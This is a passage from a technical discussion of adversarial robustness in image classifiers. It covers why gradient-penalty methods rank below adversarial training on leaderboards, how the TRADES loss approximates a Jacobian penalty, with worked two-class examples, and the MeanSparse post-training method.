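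Entry to the leaderboard is voluntary, so a method's absence is weak evidence about how well it works. The penalised Swin-B could easily be unlisted because nobody submitted it. There is no direct evidence of why particular penalty networks are missing.

Missing submissions can't explain why penalties are absent from the top, because no published pure penalty scores high enough to rank there. The highest-scoring unlisted results also come from adversarial training, so adding them would put penalties further behind first place. On ImageNet, adding AdvXL would widen the gap between the penalised Swin-B and the leader from 10.5 points to 19.4.

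### Sensitivity terms inside the leading methods

The leading CIFAR-10 networks do penalise sensitivity, in a broader sense, through the TRADES term that compares predictions on clean and attacked images. For a small change δ, this term is approximately

½ · (Jδ)ᵀ F (Jδ), with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

J is the Jacobian of the raw class scores, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. Jδ approximates the change in the scores, and F converts it into a change in the prediction. For very small attacks, TRADES therefore acts like a Jacobian penalty applied in the most damaging direction.

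At the attack sizes used in practice, the approximation falls well below the true TRADES term. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. If an attack lowers the score margin by 0.5, the approximation gives 0.011 and the true term is 0.013. If the attack lowers the margin by 3, which is enough to change the decision, the approximation gives 0.41 and the true term is 0.77. A penalty calculated from derivatives at the clean image would therefore underestimate the larger change by almost half, even if the scores changed linearly. TRADES and PGD training avoid this error by running the attack.

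MeanSparse also reduces sensitivity, by making each channel's output constant near its mean after training. It added 1.57 points of robust accuracy to the leading CIFAR-10 network and 2.56 points to the Swin-L. Nobody seems to have tried it on a network trained with a gradient penalty. It fails on normally trained networks, which suggests that it needs a network that is already robust, as the penalised Swin-B is.
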